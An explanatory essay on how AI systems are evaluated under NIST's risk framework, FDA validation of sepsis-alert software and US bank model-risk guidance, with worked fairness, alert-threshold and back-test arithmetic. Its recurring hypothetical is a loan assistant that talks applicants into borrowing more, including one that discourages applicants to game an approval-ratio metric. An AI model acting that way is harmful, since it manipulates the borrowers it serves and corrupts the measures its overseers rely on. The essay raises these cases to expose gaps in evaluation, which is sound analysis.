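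Some security measures are designed to work regardless of what a system is inclined to do. NIST has proposed ten principles for managing the identities and permissions of AI agents. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. A bank could follow them to stop its assistant from moving money without knowing whether the assistant would ever try to. The principles offer less protection when an agent can do harm within its permissions. The loan assistant has to be allowed to talk to applicants, and it could use those conversations to persuade them to borrow more.

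Privacy has perhaps the most precise metric of the seven. It comes from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about how much any one person's record can affect a result. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single person's record, and a procedure M that produces a result such as a trained model. For every set S of possible results, the guarantee is

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

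The smaller ε is, the less the person's record can affect the result. At ε = 0.1, including her record can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. At ε = 5 the factor is about 148, so calling a system "differentially private" means little without stating ε. The guarantee also limits only what a result reveals because her record was in the data. A bank's model could meet a strict limit and still infer from her spending that she may be heading for a divorce, using a pattern it learned from other customers. NIST lists such inferences among the new privacy risks of AI. It also warns that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which can affect fairness, presumably because small groups have the least data.

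NIST distinguishes between what happened in a system (transparency), how it reached a decision (explainability) and why, including what the decision means to the user (interpretability). Suppose the bank explains its loan model with a short list of rules that predicts 95% of the model's decisions. The list would be useful to most applicants, but the other 5% could include most of the borderline refusals, where people have the most reason to want an explanation. The rules could also predict a decision correctly without showing what caused it, because two models can agree on nearly every case for different reasons.

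Transparency is easier to improve because much of it is publishing information. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes draft templates for public documents about AI systems, which could make different providers' disclosures easier to compare. NIST cautions that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair.

### The system and the organisation around it

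NIST describes all seven characteristics as attributes of a socio-technical system, the technology together with the people and institutions that use it. But some depend more on the model and others on the organisation. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the bank selling its loan assistant, unchanged, to a competitor.

Either bank could quickly improve accountability and transparency without altering the model, because both depend on who keeps the records, publishes the documents and answers for the results. Validity, safety and security depend mainly on the system, but the results always relate to a particular use, so the error rate may rise if the competitor's customers are different. The other three depend partly on the system and partly on how it is used. Explainability depends on the model and the person receiving the explanation. Privacy depends on what the model has memorised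 and what data each bank collects. Fairness depends on the model's scores and the cutoff each bank applies to them.

A disposition would move with the model. If the assistant tends to talk applicants into borrowing about 10% more than they asked for, it would probably do so at both banks, unless one of them gave it instructions or controls that prevented it. Yet it could do well on almost every characteristic. Its predictions of default might be accurate for the larger loans too. It could resist attacks, protect personal data, give sound explanations for its credit decisions and come with complete documentation. If it pushed all applicants equally hard, approval rates would not differ between groups. The problem is most likely to show up in an assessment of safety, since NIST's definition includes danger to property, but only if the bank counted excessive borrowing as a danger.

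Two parts of the framework, fairness and robustness, come close to assessing a system's dispositions. A tendency to mark down one group will often show up in a fairness metric, although a gap between groups can also arise without one. Under robustness, which it treats as part of validity, NIST expects a system to minimise potential harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. Instructions are least likely to cover such settings, so this expectation is in effect about what the system favours. NIST doesn't specify a metric for it.

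The bank could still map "encourages excessive borrowing" as a possible impact and measure it with simulated applicants, but the seven characteristics don't prompt anyone to do so.

### Equal accuracy and unequal refusals

Measurements can leave a lot undecided, and fairness is the clearest example. Suppose the bank tests its loan model on two groups of 1,000 past borrowers, and already knows who defaulted. It plans to refuse future applicants whom the model flags as likely to default.

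| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who defaulted | 200 | 400 |
| Defaulters flagged | 120 | 240 |
| Good payers flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Share of flags that were right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of defaulters caught | 60% | 60% |
| Share of good payers wrongly flagged | 10% | 27% |
| Share approved | 80% | 60% |

The bank could say that its model treats the groups equally, because in both groups 60% of the people it flags default and it flags 60% of those who default. A good payer in group B could reply that the model is far more likely to refuse her than a good payer in group A. Group B's approval rate is also only 75% of group A's. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American hiring guidelines, a ratio below 80% is a sign of possible discrimination.

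Both sides have their numbers right, and the conflict follows from the different default rates. Let p be the share of a group that defaults, c the share of defaulters that the model catches, and r the share of flags that are right. In a group of N people, the model correctly flags c·p·N defaulters. Since wrong flags and right flags occur in the proportion (1 − r) to r, it wrongly flags c·p·N·(1 − r)/r good payers. The group contains (1 − p)·N good payers, so the share of them that the model wrongly flags is

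f = c · p/(1 − p) · (1 − r)/r

For group A this gives 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.667 = 10%, and for group B 0.6 × 0.667 × 0.667 = 27%. If c and r are the same for both groups, only p/(1 − p) differs, and it is larger for the group in which more people default. Good payers in that group are therefore flagged more often, unless the model catches nobody or never flags a good payer. This is called an impossibility result because, outside those two cases, no model can satisfy all three kinds of equality when default rates differ.

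A better model would wrongly flag fewer good payers, but the ratio between the two groups' rates would stay the same. If 80% of flags were right in both groups and the model still caught 60% of defaulters, it would wrongly flag 3.75% of good payers in group A and 10% in group B, which is still about 2.7 times as high.

The bank can choose which equality to give up. To wrongly flag only 10% of good payers in group B while keeping 60% of flags correct, it would have to catch only 90 of the group's 400 defaulters, down from 240. It could instead meet the four-fifths rule by approving 40 more people from group B. If it picked them at random from those flagged, about 24 would default and 16 would repay. The approval ratio would reach 80%, but the model would still wrongly flag 24% of good payers in group B.

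If group B used to pay higher interest, that may also explain some of its defaults. NIST would call this systemic bias, one of three categories of bias that it says can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate. The other two are statistical bias, such as that from an unrepresentative sample, and human-cognitive bias in how people interpret information.

A value assessment would not resolve the conflict. The same figures could come from a model that scores identical files identically or from one that marks people down for belonging to group B. A paired test like the one for the CV tool would help show which model the bank had, and the bank would have good reason to reject one that penalised group membership. But even if its model scored identical files identically, the bank would still have to decide how many extra defaults to accept for the sake of good payers in group B.

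### Who settles the trade-off

NIST acknowledges that analysis can reveal a trade-off and its extent but can't show how to resolve it, because the answer depends on "the values at play in the relevant context". It leaves the choice of metrics and exact thresholds to human judgement and expects organisations to resolve trade-offs transparently and in a way they can justify.

The organisation with the most to gain therefore sets the thresholds, as under the EU AI Act. The bank could truthfully publish that its flags are equally accurate for both groups and leave out the wrongful refusals. NIST encourages organisations to consult the people their systems affect, but nobody enforces this. "Justifiable" is also a weak standard if only the bank has to be convinced.

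Still, a standards agency seems the wrong body to decide how many good payers a bank may refuse to avoid one default. Its expertise is in measurement, and it has no particular claim to speak for borrowers or lenders. A single threshold for all sectors would also make little sense, because a wrongful flag might lead to one person being refused a loan and another being jailed. It is reasonable for NIST to leave thresholds to others, as long as someone other than the bank sets them. In lending, legislatures and courts do some of this through discrimination law. Where no such law applies, the organisation may be left to set its own thresholds.

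The same defence doesn't work for the system's dispositions. Whether the assistant talks people into larger loans is a question of fact, and an agency that develops ways to measure accuracy could also develop ways to measure this. It could then leave others to decide how much persuasion is acceptable, as it does with fairness.

### The revision of version 1.0

NIST is revising the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, but has not yet published a replacement for version 1.0. In July 2024 it published a profile that adapts the framework to generative AI, and in April 2026 it published a concept note for a similar profile on critical infrastructure.

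The reasons for the revision are at least partly political. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a note added to the agency's *Executive Summary* (2023) page. One of the framework's 19 categories of outcomes concerns workforce diversity and inclusion, so it is an obvious candidate for removal. The effect on the fairness characteristic is harder to predict, because its definition mentions equity but managing harmful bias is a broader aim that a revised version could keep in different words.

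*ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) reports that the American Bankers Association and eight other trade groups wrote to the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, as the department prepared "targeted modifications" to the framework. They asked it to preserve the core structure and functions, and praised the framework as flexible, voluntary and a common language for everyone involved. Companies that have built their procedures around the four functions have an obvious interest in keeping them, and they benefit from rules that let them set their own thresholds. But the groups' argument about a common language is sound, since a buyer and a vendor can at least agree on what they are discussing.

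NIST now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", a change that Biometric Update attributes to an executive order of September 2026. The framework has kept its old name so far.

The instruction to delete certain subjects shows that the choice of characteristics is itself a value judgement, which a new government can change. Governments can also add tests for dispositions they care about. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a draft clause for federal AI contracts from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. The clause would let the government test systems for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". A test for unprompted political opinions would be a value assessment, though a narrow one.

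NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is separately helping the GSA evaluate models before agencies use them. FedScoop could not establish whether those evaluations test for ideology, and the GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about current practice or scoring.

### The draft evaluation framework, AI 200-2

The 2023 framework calls for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) but does not detail how to design it. In August 2026 NIST published a draft method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2), and took comments on it until 6 October. The method is intended to help organisations build their own assessments for anything from simple statistical models to agents. As in a decathlon, the system goes through several "Events". These and a set of "Tools" produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

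Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, describes the four stages of an evaluation. The organisation states its objectives and organises the evaluation around them, defines and builds the measurements, applies them, and then combines and scrutinises the results. The draft contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass.

Suppose the bank wants to find out whether its assistant leads people to borrow more than they need. It could measure this as the difference between the amount an applicant first requests and the amount in the final application. It could then write several hundred conversations in which simulated applicants are uncertain, in a hurry or already in debt, and test the assistant on them. Comparing the results with those of human loan officers would help the bank interpret them, since some applicants underestimate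 what they need. This would be a value assessment, and the method suits it well.

A bank whose stated objective is to process applications faster might instead measure handling time, missing documents and agreement with past decisions, and never learn about the extra borrowing. The draft makes the link between objectives and tests more explicit than the 2023 framework does, but the organisation still sets the objectives.

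The draft also discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a good measure can stop being good when people make it a target. In the lending example, the bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from group B and needs a 64% approval rate to meet the four-fifths rule. If the assistant had discouraged 63 of the 400 unsuccessful applicants from applying, the rate would have risen to 64% without any more loans. A bank that judged the assistant by this ratio could therefore reward it for putting people off. NIST recommends several complementary methods, including tests in real conditions, and a count of abandoned applications would probably reveal this problem.

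Marks, who advises companies on risk, expects pressure to turn the draft into another checklist, because auditors want evidence and executives want a result they can understand. He proposes that managers ask what an evaluation was meant to find out, why the organisation chose its measurements, which assumptions and limitations affected the results, and what the evaluation didn't test. The last question would be useful for the bank's board to ask about the loan assistant, and a director wouldn't need technical knowledge to ask it.

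## Medical devices: validation for an intended use

NIST leaves an organisation to gather and judge its own evidence that a system is valid for a specific use, whereas a medical device manufacturer has to convince a regulator. In the United States, a company generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a device that poses more than a low risk, and software can count as a device. The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to MedTech Dive, a trade publication.

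Sepsis-warning software shows how the FDA's method works, and what happened when hospitals adopted such software without that method. Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in hospital have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, are common in other conditions. A sepsis-alert model continually recalculates a risk score from the vital signs and test results in a patient's electronic record, and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

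### What the manufacturer has to prove

The manufacturer starts by stating the device's intended use: which patients it is for, what it predicts or detects, who reads the output and what they may do with it. In April 2024 the FDA authorised its first AI tool for sepsis, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore. The tool uses 22 measurements, such as breathing rate and white blood cell count, to estimate the risk that a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reproduces the FDA's definition of this type of device, which excludes devices used as the only basis for judging whether a patient has sepsis or used to monitor response to treatment. A maker with good evidence that its tool predicts sepsis therefore can't sell it on that basis as a guide to when antibiotics can stop.

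The manufacturer also needs a reference standard, the method that determines which patients really had the condition. No single laboratory test can determine whether a patient has sepsis. Researchers often use the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and a marked worsening in a score of organ function. They usually infer that infection was suspected from records showing that a doctor ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and the patient received antibiotics at around the same time.

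Two measures then describe how well the device agrees with the reference standard. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the device flags, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag. The manufacturer should measure both on patients whose records were not used to build the model, preferably from other hospitals, because a model can pick up patterns specific to its training data. The test also needs enough patients with sepsis. If it includes 100 of them and the device flags 80, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 72% to 88%, no matter how many patients without sepsis are included.

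The FDA's requirements depend on a device's risk and on what is already on the market. A high-risk device needs premarket approval, the most demanding route. A moderate-risk device of a new type can go through the De Novo route, as the ImmunoScore did. Later devices of that type can seek 510(k) clearance by showing substantial equivalence to one already on the market. Bayesian Health, the second sepsis company to succeed, applied in March 2025 and received clearance on 30 April 2026 (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). According to its founder, the company worked with the agency for years on defining sepsis, testing the model across different hospitals and patients, assessing missed cases and alert fatigue, and planning how to monitor the product after launch (MedCity News, 2026).

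### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals were using sepsis alerts long before this. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic record software to more than half of American hospitals, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

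The best-known outside test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), used records from 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. It compared the model's scores with a definition of sepsis based on federal surveillance criteria and on diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs. The AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the results were as follows.

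| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%), yet it raised an alert for 18% of all hospitalisations. Only 12% of those alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Many of the patients it flagged were already receiving treatment. It flagged only 183 patients whose antibiotics were late, or 7% of everyone with sepsis.

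Most of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures seems to come from the reference standard. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The first version of the model also used antibiotics as one of its inputs. A model can do well on such a test partly by detecting treatment that doctors have already started, when they no longer need an alert. Singh's criticism was that Epic had chosen a definition that wasn't clinically meaningful, not that its analysis was faulty.

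The CV tool had the same problem with its managers' ratings. Hospitals can use a better standard, because organ failure shows up in laboratory results whether or not anyone suspected sepsis.

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals tune the model before using it. It added that the 183 patients might otherwise have been missed. The last point is fair, but the threshold argument is weak. The AUC doesn't depend on any threshold, and a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more than 67% of cases.

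Tests at other hospitals mostly support the Michigan result, although they vary a lot. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering more than 900,000 patients or visits and found an average AUC of 0.65. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered two county emergency departments in Texas and found a sensitivity of 14.7% when counting only alerts within six hours of sepsis. The median warning time was zero minutes.

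The researchers found all this without asking what the model was disposed to favour. They needed its scores, the patients' records and a sound definition of sepsis, and they did not have to look inside the formula. This is good evidence that a behaviour-based regime can work for a model with one narrow task and an outcome that doctors can check. But the Michigan study appeared three years after the model's release, when hundreds of hospitals had already adopted it. The same evaluation would have been far more useful before the model reached patients.

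### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It replaced the original formula with a different statistical method (gradient-boosted trees), addressed the earlier criticisms and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. According to Epic, by August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

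Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, with the scores it produced in live use. To compare the sites, they found, for each one, the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
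| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which 60% of cases are caught | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the original at every site, and its AUC was in line with what Epic had reported. Wong and colleagues also compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those expected from how common sepsis was in each group.

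The last row of the table depends on which patients the researchers counted. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that window. If they had counted those patients as missed, the sensitivity at Michigan would have been about 42% instead of 60%. Some of them were probably so ill on arrival that staff needed no alert, but a hospital that reads only the 60% figure could still overestimate how many sepsis cases the model will catch.

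Most alerts remain false even with a good AUC, because most patients don't have sepsis. The share of flagged patients who do is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

PPV is positive predictive value, and prevalence is the share of all patients with the condition. At Michigan, with a sensitivity of 0.60, a specificity of 0.83 and a prevalence of 4.1%, the formula gives a PPV of 13%. On a ward where only 1% of patients develop sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 3%. This is one reason the intended use has to specify the patient population.

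The thresholds matter just as much. A score of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to a score of 37 at Emory. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and the staff would have seen no warning on the screen. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients, which many don't do before adopting such tools.

### Where to set the alarm

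Validation can determine how many cases a threshold misses and how many false alarms it produces, but not which combination is best. For example, a hospital with 10,000 admissions, 400 of them with sepsis, could choose between two settings.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis patients flagged | 320 | 240 |
| Sepsis patients missed | 80 | 160 |
| False alarms | 2,400 | 960 |
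| Share of alerts that are right | 12% | 20% |

The lower threshold catches another 80 patients at the price of another 1,440 false alarms, or 18 for each extra patient. It is the better choice if missing a case is worse than 18 false alarms. More generally, let w be the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one missed case, and p a patient's probability of sepsis. The expected harm of staying silent is p × w and that of raising an alert is 1 − p, so staff should get an alert when

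p > 1/(1 + w)

If w is 18, the threshold should correspond to a risk of about 5%. If w is 8, it should be about 11%.

No amount of data on sepsis can determine w. A patient whose case is missed may die, or doctors may notice the illness themselves an hour later. A false alarm takes up a nurse's time and may lead to unnecessary antibiotics. Too many false alarms also make staff slower to respond to real ones, so the harm of one more depends on how many there already are. For version 2, Wong and colleagues calculated 21 to 35 alerts for each case that followed within 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for the same patient for eight hours, which cuts the total considerably but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

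Epic says each health system should set the threshold for each type of user. This seems sensible, since a rapid response team can handle more false alarms than a nurse with ten patients. But two people with identical test results may then get different warnings at different hospitals without knowing it. Not all companies describe the trade-off so openly. An executive at Bayesian Health, quoted in CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, called missing a single case "catastrophic", which, taken literally, would justify an alert for every patient.

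The people who configure the device make this choice, so assessing the model's dispositions would not help with it, just as it would not help with the fairness trade-off in lending.

### Updates the FDA authorises in advance

A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device normally needs a new submission. This rule works better for an infusion pump than for a model that its maker wants to retrain every year. To address this, the FDA lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how each will be made and tested, and their possible risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

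For a sepsis alert, the plan might allow yearly retraining on recent patients. It could require the new version to reach 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity on records from hospitals that contributed no training data, and keep the old version in use if the new one fell short. The plan would not cover extending the device from adults to children, because that would change the intended use. A plan could also specify adjusting a model to each hospital's own patients, as Epic does with version 2.

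The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, years before Congress gave it explicit authority, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and again in August 2025. The August document covers what a plan must contain, how it affects labelling and quality systems, and when a change still needs a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

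Unless the manufacturer adds a separate target for cancer patients, a retrained sepsis model could meet both targets overall and still get worse for these patients, whose blood counts are often abnormal for reasons other than sepsis.

The FDA has not yet finalised its broader guidance on AI devices. In January 2025 it published a draft on managing these devices from design to monitoring and on what a marketing submission should include. The agency gave the draft second-tier priority for the 2026 fiscal year. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the draft moved to the top tier on 1 October 2026, so the FDA now aims to finalise it within 12 months.

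### Tools without review, and monitoring after launch

The law exempts software that supports a clinician's decision from FDA review if it meets four criteria. In 2022 the agency stated that software giving a risk score or the probability of a condition should count as a device, which seemed to bring sepsis alerts under its authority. It relaxed this guidance in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026), the agency no longer considers how automated the software is or whether the clinician has to decide quickly, both of which are concerns with a sepsis alert. Other criteria remain, including whether the clinician can understand the basis for a recommendation, so the change does not exempt every such tool. But it makes it more likely that some will be used with only the testing that their makers and buyers choose to do.

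Monitoring a device in use is harder than testing it beforehand, because its alerts affect the outcomes used to judge them. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics. Under the usual way of applying Sepsis-3, those orders count as evidence of suspected infection, so the alert can help turn a doubtful case into a confirmed one, which then counts as a correct prediction. Early treatment can also prevent the organ failure that the definition requires, in which case a useful alert counts as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the first effect may have inflated their accuracy figures for version 2. They think it was probably small, since sepsis rates stayed the same after the switch and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old model. They also note that the field has no standard solution and that their study did not measure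 whether the alerts saved lives.

It is also unclear who should do the monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are looser than they should be. Academic hospitals like hers examine AI tools closely, she said, but vendors' products don't always keep working well. A small hospital without a data science team would have to rely on those vendors.

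### Devices built on generative models

None of the 1,500 or so authorised devices uses generative AI, the kind of model that writes text or produces images. Some generative devices are in development, including tools that draft a radiologist's report from a chest X-ray. A pilot programme lets some companies collect data from real patients without prior authorisation. One participant uses an AI voice agent to offer cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone.

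In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how it might regulate such devices. The FDA stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency is taking comments until 19 October and plans to draft guidance in the coming fiscal year.

The paper grades risk on two scales: how far the software directs or takes action, and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Its main proposal is modelled on how doctors qualify, through exams, supervised practice and periodic reassessment. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes its two stages. The manufacturer would first run benchmarks of clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour and performance in new settings. It would then confirm the results in conditions closer to practice, such as with actors playing patients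 or in a "shadow" trial, where the device processes real cases but staff don't see its output.

Lenz, who advises device companies, sees this largely as verification and validation under new names. Her more serious criticism is that the paper doesn't explain how a manufacturer should set acceptance criteria for a device whose output varies. Someone has to define a good answer before anyone can count the bad ones, and doctors disagree on some clinical questions. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which Lenz notes it has been reluctant to do in the past. Caution seems justified, since even a sepsis score is hard to monitor.

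Generative devices also change where the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms is made. A hospital can see and adjust the threshold on a sepsis score. A model that drafts X-ray reports makes the trade-off in each draft, through whether it mentions a faint shadow or suggests another scan, and no single number controls this. How readily it reports a possible problem is then one of its dispositions. Testers can still measure this by giving the model several thousand X-rays with known findings and counting what it mentions and what it leaves out. That test would be both a conventional validation study and a value assessment, and both could use the FDA's existing concepts of sensitivity and specificity.

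But the results might not hold for long, because many manufacturers will build on another company's general-purpose model. If that company updates its model, the drafts could become more or less cautious without any change by the manufacturer. Covington explains that the FDA expects manufacturers to evaluate the finished device and is asking how they could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. The FDA also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, which device makers could then cite in their own applications.

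## Bank models: validation against outcomes

Banks can check many of their models against recorded outcomes, which are a firmer standard than a diagnosis. A bank's own accounts show whether a borrower has repaid or fallen behind. The main thing set by convention is how late a payment must be, often 90 days, before the bank counts the loan as in default. American supervisors have built a validation regime around comparing models' predictions with outcomes like these.

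In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models.

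### Which models count, and how much

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The bank's credit-scoring formula qualifies, but a spreadsheet that divides an applicant's debt payments by her income does not, because it is simple arithmetic. A fixed rule that refuses anyone who went bankrupt in the past two years also doesn't qualify if it is not based on such a theory. The 2011 definition didn't contain the word "complex", so the new one probably excludes some small tools that banks used to validate.

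A model's materiality largely determines how much scrutiny it deserves. Materiality combines exposure (how much business depends on the output) and purpose (what the bank uses the output for). A formula the bank uses to decide on billions of dollars of loans is material. The bank may only need to list a model that forecasts how many people will phone the call centre, and watch for changes that would make it matter more. The agencies separately consider a model's inherent risk, which rises with complexity, doubtful assumptions and poor data. They also warn that a sound, accurate model can carry high risk if people misuse it, for instance by scoring small businesses with a formula meant for personal loans.

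The guidance relies heavily on "effective challenge", meaning that objective experts criticise the model and get it changed where necessary. These experts need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to have an effect. A validator who finds that a model underestimates defaults achieves little if the head of lending can ignore her. The provider of the CV tool had no comparable critic under the EU AI Act, while a medical device maker has one outside the company. A bank's validators usually work for the bank, and the agencies acknowledge that this can create conflicts of interest, but they consider the rigour of the review more important than the reviewers' position in the organisation.

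### The three parts of validation

The validators check a model's conceptual soundness by reviewing its design, assumptions, data and development tests. For the loan formula, they might ask why the developers expected income and repayment history to predict default, and whether the training data included a recession. If a model's theory is hard to assess, they can use interpretability measures or compare the model with another one. They may look inside a model, but only to check whether its estimates are reliable.

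In outcomes analysis, banks compare a model's output with what happened. This includes back-testing, in which they compare earlier predictions with known results. Through ongoing monitoring, they then check whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change.

Validation generally comes before first use. If an urgent business need prevents this, the agencies advise the bank to tell those affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use. The same principles apply to vendor models, even when the bank can't see the code or data. In that case, it has to learn what it can about the design and rely more on its own outcomes analysis.

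### A back-test with 60 defaults too many

Suppose the loan formula predicts that 2% of a year's 10,000 loans will default, which comes to 200 loans, but 260 do. The validator wants to know how often a correct model would be this far out. If each of n loans defaults independently with probability p, the number of defaults has a standard deviation of

√(np(1 − p)) = √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

A correct model should then produce between about 173 and 227 defaults in 19 years out of 20. The actual figure, 260, is 4.3 standard deviations above the prediction. The exact binomial probability of 260 or more defaults is roughly 1 in 40,000, so the validator would conclude that the prediction was too low.

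She would also look for the source of the error. The results might break down like this.

| Risk band | Loans | Predicted default rate | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 0.5% | 20 | 21 |
| B | 3,000 | 1% | 30 | 33 |
| C | 2,000 | 3% | 60 | 66 |
| D | 1,000 | 9% | 90 | 140 |

Band D accounts for 50 of the 60 extra defaults. Perhaps the bank lowered its cutoff that year and lent to people unlike those in the training data. While the cause is being investigated, the bank could apply an overlay, which is a manual adjustment to the model's output, to assume a default rate of 14% in band D. If the problem persists, the bank may have to recalibrate the formula or build a new one.

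This reasoning assumes independent defaults, which is unrealistic. When a large employer closes or interest rates rise, many borrowers get into difficulty at once. If ρ is the correlation between the defaults of any two loans, the standard deviation becomes

√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation | Distance of 260 from the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 4.3 standard deviations |
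| 0.001 | 46 | 1.3 standard deviations |
| 0.01 | 141 | 0.4 standard deviations |

A correlation of 0.001 is far too small to notice between two loans, but across 10,000 loans it would produce 260 defaults in roughly one year in ten. At a correlation of 0.01, 260 defaults would be unremarkable.

A larger portfolio hardly helps, because even a million loans from a single year show only one instance of the variation between years. A correlation of 0.001 is equivalent to the true default rate varying by about 0.44 percentage points from year to year. Data from more years does help, since a default rate that averaged 2.6% over ten independent years would again be about four standard deviations too high. But recessions affect neighbouring years, so the bank would need more than ten calendar years to get evidence that strong.

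The validator therefore has to judge whether the model is wrong or the year was unusually bad. The table of risk bands can help, because a downturn would probably have caused more defaults among safer borrowers too. She could also check whether other lenders' losses rose. The back-test is still useful, but one year's total is much weaker evidence than it would be if defaults were independent.

### What repayment can't reveal

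The back-test uses only predictions and repayment records. These are enough to check much of what matters about a scoring formula, including some kinds of bias. If the formula overestimated the risk of one group, borrowers in that group would default less often than predicted, and a validator could see this by comparing groups. The CV tool didn't allow such a check, because its managers' preferences were part of the ratings. The loan records are also incomplete, because they don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

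The back-test would also miss an assistant that talks applicants into larger loans. If the formula accounts for the larger amounts, defaults may match its predictions exactly. A borrower who keeps up her payments by heating her home less counts as a success. The agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and in this case the bank has earned more interest and suffered no such consequences.

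Testing default predictions gives a validator no reason to look for this, or to check whether the assistant mentions a cheaper product. The bank has no record of what would have happened if the assistant had acted differently, and repayment is a poor measure of whether the advice was good.

### Generative AI falls outside the guidance

SR 26-2 would not apply to the assistant anyway. The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI in a footnote because these are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leave each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. The exclusion doesn't extend to other machine learning, so the scoring formula is still covered. If an assistant interviews the applicant, passes her figures to the formula and explains the result, the guidance covers only the formula, which is the easiest part to test.

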